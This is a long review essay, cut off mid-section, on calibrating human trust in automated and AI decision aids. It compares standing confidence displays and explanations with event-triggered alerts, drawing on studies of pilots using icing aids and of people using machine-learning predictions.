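# Continuous transparency and event-triggered alerts as ways to keep trust in AI calibrated

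## Calibrated trust, standing displays and triggered alerts

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to the system's actual reliability. The idea comes from research on autopilots, process control and other machinery that people supervise, and it now extends to software that reads medical scans, drives cars or answers questions in conversation. All of these systems make mistakes, so their users must repeatedly decide whether to rely on them, and they sometimes accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones.

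Designers have tried two ways to keep trust in AI calibrated. Continuous transparency shows people information about the system's state, confidence or reasoning at all times or with every output. An event-triggered alert appears only when a stated condition is met, such as signs of trust drift, a growing gap between a person's trust and the system's reliability. Both are cues, signals meant to help a person judge how far to rely on the system. Whether a cue works depends on how trust and mistakes are defined, and researchers have not always defined them the same way.

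### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) sets out the account that much later work follows. Trust is a person's belief that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, though Lee and See call it an attitude that people form from such beliefs. Reliance is the observable act of using the system's output or handing it a task. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

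Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. They also define resolution as how much trust changes when capability changes. A driver who trusts a lane-keeping system equally on a dry motorway and in heavy snow has poor resolution, even if that level of trust matches the system's average reliability over the year.

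The field describes the resulting failures with two terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after a navigation fault, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

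Calibrated trust is easy to confuse with calibrated system confidence. System confidence is the system's own estimate of the chance that a given output is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain that if this estimate is well calibrated, answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The 11 language models they examined reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The gap was wider on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but they were right less than 10% of the time.

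A system may have good confidence estimates that never reach the person using it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from three language models, each with the model's explanation but without its numerical confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's ratings scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old by now and the size of the gap may have changed, but the study shows that a model can hold information about its reliability that its ordinary explanations do not convey, which a confidence display is meant to pass on to the user.

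### Two error rates

The simplest way to measure reliance is to look at the AI's right and wrong outputs separately. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Both rates are necessary because an average can look perfect even when the individual decisions are poor.

Suppose an AI system gives a yes-or-no reading for each of 100 scans and gets 80 right. Ana and Ben both know its record, both say they trust it "about 80%", and each accepts 80 of its readings. When they reject a reading, they record the opposite answer.

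| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong readings accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| All readings accepted (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% |
| Final answers right (of 100) | 68 | 92 |

Nobody could tell the two apart from a questionnaire or a count of acceptances. Yet Ana accepts right and wrong readings at the same rate, and would have done better to accept everything, which yields 80 right answers.

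Ana lacks Ben's sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory assumes that how sound an output seems to a person varies, among right outputs and among wrong ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. Here d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Ana's d′ is zero, the level expected by chance, and Ben's is about 2.5.

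The same theory separately defines the criterion, which is how sound an output must seem before a person accepts it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. This matters for judging warnings because a warning can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. If a general caution makes Ana accept only half of all outputs, right or wrong, her over-reliance drops from 80% to 50%, which looks like an improvement, but her under-reliance rises from 20% to 50% and her right answers fall from 68 to 50.

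Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, similarly separate two losses in payoff. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They wanted to resolve an apparent contradiction in earlier work. Teams of a person and an AI often beat the person alone but lose to the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow the AI more. Yet researchers who counted errors in such experiments found that most of the loss came from accepting bad recommendations. Both findings can hold if people follow the AI too seldom overall and also follow it in the wrong cases.

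People's sensitivity to the difference between good and bad advice seems to be low. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on topics from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. By the formula above, those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4. The AI was also right in most of these disagreements, so people made more errors by rejecting correct advice than by adopting wrong advice, and a remedy aimed only at over-reliance would not have addressed the larger problem.

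Over-reliance rates from different experiments are not always comparable because definitions vary. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. A simpler definition also counts people who were already wrong and agreed with a wrong AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simpler definition, ten used the stricter one and two used a third scheme. The stricter definition separates following the AI from merely happening to agree with it, but it requires participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice, and in many workplaces nobody does that.

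All these measures need a known right answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many real decisions have none. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool for advice at a fork in the trail. The hiker takes the path that the tool correctly identifies as shorter, finds no shelter there from a storm, and slips and is hurt. The hiker's trust was well calibrated about distance, but knowing this is of little use. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration makes sense where the options and outcomes are well defined. Tasks like finding a pothole or reading a scan fit that condition much better than open-ended advice does.

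### Reasons to rely other than trust

A harder problem is that many of the experiments do not measure trust. The researchers observe that a person followed the system and infer that the person trusted it. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way, by counting how often people follow the AI.

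People also go along with a system to save effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) draws on the psychological idea of "cognitive misers", people who favour quick judgments over careful scrutiny when they can. The stakes affect this tendency. According to Raees and Papangelis, people are less likely to over-rely when a mistake might mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are rating the sentiment of a tweet. Reliance can differ in this way even if the system is equally reliable at both tasks.

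Two other studies, though their evidence is more limited, are also hard to reconcile with the assumption that more reliance means more trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because approaching an expert involves social barriers that asking a machine does not. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study, the share of participants who used AI daily rose from 76.2% to 95.7%, while participants' confidence in their ability to verify its answers declined. Neither result comes from a controlled test of why people rely on AI.

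Questionnaires avoid the inference, but their answers may not predict behaviour. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) gave more than 900 people a nine-item trust scale after a short video about facial recognition for policing or payments. The respondents rated technology they had only watched, not used, and the researchers say it remains uncertain how far a disposition to trust turns into behaviour.

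If Ana accepts readings without checking them because she wants to go home, her beliefs about the system may already be accurate, in which case she would learn nothing new from a reliability gauge. Easier ways to check a reading might help her more. An alert could still change her behaviour by making her pause, but that would be weak evidence that her trust had changed.

### What each remedy costs

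Continuous transparency can take the form of a confidence meter, a band of uncertainty around a forecast, or an explanation beside every recommendation. The information is available before anything goes wrong, and providing it requires no theory of what the user is thinking. But looking at a display takes time away from the task, and Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the salience of state indicators among the things that affect how well people monitor automation. Users may also stop noticing an indicator that has looked much the same for weeks, and so miss a change when it comes. More information can even make people worse at catching errors. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) cites an experiment in which people with a more transparent model became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because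 of information overload.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) argues that people revise their trust when they meet new evidence, but someone with a settled habit may meet none until the habit changes. A person who never uses the system does not see it succeed, and one who always uses it does not learn how well they would have done alone. On this argument, alerts are useful because the prompt to change the habit has to come from outside.

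The choice of trigger for an alert matters as much as the wording. A system-state trigger responds to the machine, for example when its confidence falls below a threshold or two of its components disagree. A user-state trigger responds to the person, when behaviour or reports suggest that their trust is drifting out of calibration. Okamura and Yamada's drone simulator has a user-state trigger that depends on people repeatedly choosing automatic inspection where they would probably do better by hand. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest monitoring engagement, because a user who has become passive may trust too much and one who keeps intervening may trust too little.

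System-state triggers are easier to build because they don't need an estimate of anyone's trust, but this also means they go off for users who are already suspicious. They also rely on the system's confidence, which tends to be unreliable on hard cases. On the age-at-death questions that Michael and colleagues used, average confidence was 34% where the true chance was below 10%, so an alert set to fire below 30% could have failed to fire for many of the worst answers.

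A user-state trigger can limit alerts to the people who need them, provided the designer can identify those people. Heavy reliance is a fault only if the system does worse than the person would, so the detector has to estimate the system's reliability as well as the user's trust. If it infers trust from behaviour, it can't distinguish a credulous user from one who has accurate beliefs about the system but is too tired to check its outputs. Delay is even harder to avoid, because a single acceptance isn't evidence of overtrust, and by the time several form a pattern the user may have acted on a bad output. A more sensitive detector responds sooner but produces more false alarms (alerts when the condition they report is absent), which Parasuraman and Riley name as a common cause of disuse.

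### A fair comparison

To find out which remedy works and whether one adds anything to the other, an experimenter needs to assign people at random to four groups.

| | No alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| **No display** | Neither remedy | Alert only |
| **Display** | Display only | Both |

The difference between "neither" and "display only" gives the effect of transparency by itself. The difference between "display only" and "both" gives what an alert adds for people who already have the display. The "alert only" group is needed to determine whether the display contributed to the effect in the combined condition.

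The display and the alert must also carry the same information. Suppose the display is a small grey gauge in the corner that reads "reliability 50%", and the alert is a large red sign in the middle of the screen that reads "You may do better by hand". If the alert group performs better, the cause could be the alert's timing, its advice, or its size and colour. To isolate timing, the alert would have to show the same reading as the gauge, at the same size and in the same place, but only when the triggering condition holds. It would still be somewhat more noticeable than the gauge, because things that appear suddenly catch the eye. Another group that received the same alerts at random times would show how much of the benefit came from interruption alone.

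*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for the four-group layout, though both of its factors are standing displays. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. Independently of that, some received explanations. The team kept the AI's accuracy at 75% whether its two assessments agreed or conflicted, so that any change in behaviour would come from the display rather than the quality of the advice.

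Seeing the two assessments agree made people accept the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them conflict made no difference to decisions. Mishra and colleagues suggest, among other changes, showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, which would turn a standing display into an alert with a system-state trigger. That would remove the false reassurance, but it might not help people catch errors, since participants who saw conflicts did not act on them. They had little reason to, because conflict in this experiment did not indicate that the advice was wrong. A test of the proposal would need a system whose conflicts do predict mistakes, and a group that sees the assessments only when they conflict.

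Comparisons also seldom run long enough to be fair. Over weeks of ordinary work, people stop noticing displays and become irritated by alerts, which a single session on a crowdsourcing site cannot reproduce. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 papers on trust calibration and counted 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies.

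## Pilots shown how confident an icing aid is

Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft hard to control before the crew notice anything wrong. When ice caused a commuter aircraft to roll out of control near Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994, its flight recorder was logging 96 quantities. Many of them later helped investigators find the cause, but none reached the crew in time to help.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a project to give pilots that kind of information during flight. The aid's neural network uses airspeed, control positions and other readings to estimate how badly ice is affecting the aircraft, and a cockpit display shows the result. Pilots have few other ways to find out. In a survey for the project, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, although they cannot see the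 tail and may see little at night.

Two simulator experiments tested what pilots do when such an aid is sometimes wrong. Researchers cite the later one more often than any other study in support of continuous transparency, and the earlier one shows why it was needed.

### Wrong advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder ran the earlier experiment, which Bragg and colleagues summarise. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time. Its mistakes were dangerous because a tail stall requires nearly the opposite recovery to a wing stall.

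Bragg and colleagues give stall rates of 30% without the aid, 18% with accurate advice and 89% with wrong advice. Accurate advice helped with either display, but wrong advice did more harm as a command than as a status report. It also did more harm when the icing was of an unfamiliar kind. With a command, the pilot doesn't have to work out what to do from a diagnosis, but loses a chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit. Bragg and colleagues therefore prefer commands only for emergencies such as a stall, where a quick response is worth the risk of a wrong one. They favour status displays when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

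If those stall rates held for every approach with ice, pilots using the aid would stall about 39% of the time, more often than pilots without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for the two groups to stall equally often. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research that puts the threshold lower, at 70–75% reliability, below which automation may do more harm than good. By either estimate, an aid that is right 70% of the time is of doubtful value to a pilot who can't tell when its advice is wrong.

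### A fixed figure and a changing one

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether seeing the aid's confidence could help pilots tell them apart. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, again 70%. The other group saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. Price's (2012) Clemson University dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, describes the display as a line graph covering the current task and the previous four.

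Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. According to Price, the pilots with the fixed figure made about twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, especially under a heavy workload.

Pilots who could see the aid's confidence were also more likely than the other group to reverse a first action that was not working. This matters because pilots in an icing encounter often have to act before they are certain of the diagnosis, and they may still avoid an accident if they abandon a wrong response soon enough.

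McGuirl and Sarter also asked the pilots to estimate the aid's accuracy, and the pilots who received updates came closer to the true figure. Such estimates measure trust more directly than a count of how often someone follows advice. The result is surprising because the other group had been told the aid's overall accuracy at the start. Perhaps those pilots gave more weight to recent failures than to that figure.

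### Why case-by-case information can help

An overall reliability figure helps a pilot decide how much to rely on an icing aid in general, but not which pieces of its advice to trust more than others. Suppose an aid diagnoses 100 icing encounters and gets 70 right, while a pilot working alone would get 64 right. A pilot who knows only these totals should follow the aid every time.

Now suppose the aid reports high confidence in 50 of the encounters and low confidence in the other 50, and that the pilot alone would do equally well in both sets.

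| Policy | Right at high confidence (of 50) | Right at low confidence (of 50) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Always diagnose alone | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Follow the aid only at high confidence | 48 | 32 | 80 |

Only a pilot who can see the aid's confidence can use the third policy. In Lee and See's terms, the fixed figure can calibrate trust on average, but only the changing figure can improve the resolution of that trust.

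The ten extra correct diagnoses depend on the aid's confidence reports and on the pilot's ability to diagnose the cases the aid gets wrong. The display would be useless if the aid reported high confidence as often when it was wrong as when it was right, and of little use if the pilot misdiagnosed the same cases as the aid. A pilot who could diagnose only 22 of the low-confidence cases correctly alone would gain nothing from knowing which cases they were. The instructor pilots had considerable skill to fall back on, which many users of decision aids lack.

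The same information may explain the reversals. If the aid's confidence in its diagnosis was low and the aircraft does not respond as expected, the diagnosis is probably wrong. A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 70% of the time will find it harder to tell a wrong diagnosis from a slow recovery.

Overall reliability figures still have some effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), people searched for underwater mines with an automated detector, and those who were informed of its false alarm rate trusted it more. Their own readiness to report a mine stayed much the same whether the detector gave few false alarms or many, while the readiness of uninformed participants shifted with the detector's. However, informed participants could not tell from the rate which detections were false.

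### What the comparison leaves open

McGuirl and Sarter compared two standing sources of information. Neither group received an event-triggered alert, so the experiment can't show whether a warning at moments of low confidence would have worked as well as the graph or added anything to it. The graph may have acted partly as an alert, since a sudden drop in a line can attract attention. The pilot result appears to contradict Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, in which people continued to over-rely despite a standing reliability display.

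The experiment also provides little evidence about how much attention the display took up. Each session included one equipment failure, which pilots were supposed to notice on a panel, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took the lack of a difference as a sign that the confidence display was no extra burden. Price objects that a test everyone fails cannot reveal a difference. The objection seems right, because the display might have taken up a good deal of attention without making the score any worse.

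The study is also limited because the aid's confidence was accurate by design. McGuirl and Sarter, as quoted by Price, defined system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". Builders of real systems have to achieve that accuracy, and a pilot who learned to rely on a misleading graph could do worse than one who saw only the fixed figure.

### Confidence displays in other tasks

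Later researchers tried simpler displays on people with less expertise. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then showed its confidence that the image contained an enemy target as a coloured bar with a percentage, like the scores that now accompany some AI advice. When the aid showed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, that share of the images contained a target.

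The students' answers closely followed the confidence displayed. With clear images, they reported a target in about 77% of cases when the aid showed 75% confidence, 52% when it showed 50% and 34% when it showed 25%. Spain and Bliss read this as good calibration, but they also found that when no target was present, students wrongly reported one 63% of the time if the aid showed 75% confidence, compared with 36% without an aid.

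Always reporting a target when the aid was 75% confident would have been a better policy than matching the percentage. It would have made the students right in 75% of those cases, whereas the averages imply that they were right in about 70%. The display changed how readily they reported a target, but they were poor at picking out the cases in which the aid was wrong.

Price's own experiment tested whether the format of the display matters. One hundred people aged 18 to 27 had 45 seconds to choose a prescription drug plan from a table of 15. An aid suggested a plan, and participants could accept it, reject it or look at some alternatives first. Four groups each saw the aid's confidence in a different format: a number, a pie chart, a verbal category or a cartoon face that ranged from sad to happy. A fifth group did not see the aid's confidence.

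Price expected the faces and verbal categories to work best because people might respond to them with less effort. The format made no difference to trust, accuracy or speed, even though some formats were easier to read than others. In a preliminary experiment, people who were also playing a block-matching game took 1.6 seconds to identify the level on a numbered pie chart and 1.9 seconds to identify it from a face.

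A bigger problem for the case for transparency is that the group without a display behaved much like the others. Price scored reliance from 1 (rejecting a suggestion at once) to 4 (accepting it at once). In the half of the experiment where confidence matched reliability, people with a display had an average reliance of 2.10 when the aid was right 25% of the time and 3.15 when it was right 75% of the time, compared with about 2.2 and 2.94 for people without one. The somewhat steeper rise with a display might reflect a small benefit, but Price found no significant difference in calibration between the groups, which had only 20 people each.

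The display was more clearly linked to people's trust ratings than to their choices. Those who saw the aid's confidence rated it as more trustworthy when that confidence was higher. The ratings of people without a display did not differ significantly between the levels, even though their behaviour did. An experimenter who used only questionnaires could therefore have credited the display with an improvement that hardly showed in people's choices.

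In the other half of the experiment, the aid was right 67% of the time whatever confidence it displayed. People trusted it less and chose less accurately when it displayed 25% confidence, and Price concludes that misleadingly low confidence caused harm. But trust and accuracy fell similarly on the same trials in the group without a display, so harder questions may explain at least part of the result.

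A highly reliable aid leaves less room for confidence information to help. Megan Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, covers three experiments in which people did a yes-or-no detection task with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid improved their performance, but they fell far short of the best possible use of it, and graded judgments helped them no more than yes-or-no cues. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), Bartlett and McCarley varied how the aid presented its cues and again found no effect on how much people depended on it.

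The pilot result therefore does not carry over to every aid that displays its confidence. One likely reason is that some advice is easy to check. Price's participants had the whole table of plans in front of them and could see when a suggestion failed to meet the criteria. A pilot can't look at the tail, and the students could not look again at a radar image that had vanished after a second, so neither had an easy substitute for the information that the aid's confidence gave them.

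Workload may also affect whether showing confidence helps. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people managed uncrewed vehicles using automated advice. Showing them the automation's confidence did not improve their accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although a more transparent display did make their use of the advice more accurate. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies in which people performed better with alarms that signalled the likelihood of a problem than with simple on-off alarms. Participants in those studies also had a second task, so they perhaps had less time to verify the advice. This could also explain the pilots' results, since they had an aircraft to fly and, without the updated display, were most prone to follow wrong advice when they were busiest.

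## Confidence scores and explanations shown with every AI recommendation

In McGuirl and Sarter's study, pilots made fewer errors when they could see an icing aid's confidence change from case to case. Researchers have since tried similar displays with machine-learning models that predict incomes, assess skin lesions and answer logic questions. Many have also added an explanation of each recommendation, which the icing aid lacked.

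These displays can show the system's overall accuracy, its confidence in each output, or an explanation that describes how it reached the output or gives reasons for it. Only confidence directly addresses whether the user should accept a particular output. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, users given an explanation must turn information about the system's process into a judgment about its performance, and some people can do this much better than others.

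### The first tests with machine-learning models

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment in which 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, making their own prediction first and then deciding whether to switch to the model's. Half saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's actual results.

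Participants who could see the model's confidence switched to its prediction more often when that confidence was over 80%, while those who could not see it switched about equally often whether the model was sure or unsure. This held even for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. Between 50% and 80% confidence, the display made little difference. Calibration therefore improved mostly because people followed confident predictions more often, and hardly at all because they were more cautious about uncertain ones.

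Yet the final answers were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and participants did worse at every level of model confidence. They had nothing better to replace the model's low-confidence predictions with, and they had usually reached the same answer already when its confidence was high. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by removing marital status from the model's data and telling them so, but this made no difference either.

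In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart instead of the confidence figure. The chart explained each prediction by showing how much each fact had raised or lowered it. People switched at much the same rate whatever the model's confidence, even though a doubtful prediction should look doubtful on such a chart, because no single bar stands out. Nine participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but larger experiments also found little sign of one.

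In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied people working on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. With the AI's advice, some teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they loosened people's criterion for accepting advice without improving their sensitivity to its quality.

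If an AI is much more accurate than its users, explanations can improve their accuracy just by making them accept more of its recommendations, without helping them tell which ones are right. Zhang and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Explanations improved people's accuracy, but they also increased acceptance of right and wrong predictions alike, which was bound to help given so large a gap. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), 300 people judged incomes and the risk of reoffending. The AI's predictions helped with incomes, but explanations added no significant improvement on either task.

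Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that transparency could do harm. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied features such as floor area and number of bathrooms by fixed weights. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

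People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although its estimates were better than theirs, so transparency did not reduce under-reliance. The model priced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms too high, and people who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who could not.

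Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layouts. When they asked for an estimate before introducing the model, people with the transparent version corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual layout, and among them the gap between the transparent and opaque models almost disappeared. The note was an event-triggered alert, since it appeared only beside odd apartments. It removed the harm caused by showing the extra detail all the time, but the researchers knew in advance which apartments would mislead the model. Designers of real systems seldom know which cases will do so.

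### Pooling the experiments

Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed calibration studies and concluded that greater transparency was "no panacea". Confidence levels, uncertainty information and reliability updates often helped calibrate trust, but they added to people's workload in some studies and led to over-trust when the cues were unreliable. The results for explanations were less consistent. Some studies found a benefit, others found none, and in one, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable.

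Many of the successes are also weaker than they sound, because researchers most often counted trust as calibrated if people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Someone could pass this test while overestimating both systems, for example by expecting 85% accuracy from one that is right 60% of the time and 95% accuracy from one that is right 90% of the time.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of over 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor that uses AI agents to find new studies and extract their results, puts the shortfall at 0.35.

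These averages do not isolate the effect of transparency, because they compare teams with individuals rather than comparing teams with and without a display. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. In the second case, people would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

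In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared an overall accuracy figure with two figures that changed from case to case. Their 272 online participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and found out after each of 40 judgments whether they had been right. One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One of these groups saw only the predictions. Each of the other three also saw either a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy on similar people.

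The researchers produced the figure for similar people by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict the first model's errors. The tree sorted people into groups by their attributes, and the display showed the share of the relevant group that the first model had classified correctly. A participant might read that the AI was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for similar people.

The table shows each group's average score and how its odds of following the AI compared with those of the group that saw only predictions. Odds are the chance of following divided by the chance of not following, so doubling them would raise a 75% chance of following to about 86%. The last two columns separate the AI's eight mistakes into those where the case-by-case figures were misleadingly high and those where they were suitably low.

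| Information shown | Final answers right | Odds of following: AI right | AI wrong, figures high | AI wrong, figures low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

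The overall figure made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI in general. The increase was statistically significant only when the AI was right, but it was about as large when the AI was wrong. Following the AI more helped people little, because they were already nearly as accurate as it was.

Both case-by-case confidence figures roughly doubled the odds that people followed correct predictions, reducing under-reliance. When the AI was wrong, a low figure made people follow it less, while a high figure made them follow it more than people who saw no figure. Across all eight mistakes, neither display significantly changed over-reliance. Behzad and colleagues had deliberately given half of the mistakes misleadingly high figures, so a model that was usually unsure when wrong would probably have produced a better result.

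The two groups with case-by-case figures got only between one and two more answers right out of 40 than the group without AI. This is weaker evidence than the differences in how often people followed the AI, because the researchers assigned people at random to the four groups with AI but collected the data for the group without AI separately.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies this experiment's findings to physicians. It reports that showing the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but that showing its accuracy on similar cases did, and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't fully support this. A plain confidence score improved the accuracy of decisions at least as much as showing accuracy on similar cases. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases were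 more likely to follow it than people who saw only the prediction. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also members of the public judging incomes, and physicians treating patients may behave differently.

An overall accuracy figure can be more useful when a person and a system differ widely in skill. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people tried to spot computer-generated faces with an AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and they did better when they knew its accuracy. When the researchers falsely described the better AI as 60% accurate, people agreed with it less, but still more than with the weaker one, evidently because they had noticed some of the difference themselves. Even people who knew that the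 AI was 90% accurate were right only 65% of the time, although they could have reached 90% by copying it.

People do not always notice how good a system is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who used an AI lie detector without knowing its quality expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whether it was good or poor. They therefore overrated the poorer detectors, and an accurate label would have given them new information.

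### Describing a system's weaknesses

Another approach is to tell people in words where a system tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found mixed results. In a task of telling two types of woodpecker apart, people who saw only the AI's prediction did worse than people without AI, and adding a description of the AI's weakness removed this harm. On another task, descriptions raised overall accuracy mainly because people relied more on the AI in ordinary cases, but people did no better on the cases that the descriptions covered. Knowing about a specific weakness may have reassured them about everything else, which would reduce under-reliance but not over-reliance.

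Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a more general disclosure on 418 members of the UK public. Each participant rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Every assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score that reflected how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that influenced the result. The groups differed only in their introductions. One group saw no examples, and others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment.

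Only the fifth introduction reliably affected calibration, and only in ratings of individual cases, not on a general trust questionnaire. The set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Calibration also did not improve with experience. The researchers did not tell participants the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, whereas Behzad and colleagues' participants received feedback after every judgment.

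Participants rated the assessments but did not have to accept or reject them, so the experiment does not show whether disclosure would have changed what people do. They also struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. A short introduction may be a weak tool anyway, because users must remember it and work out which later cases it applies to.

### Explanations of puzzles and arguments

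Language models can now explain almost any answer in fluent prose. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments to test whether such explanations help people. The participants were science and engineering students, who were paid for each right answer.

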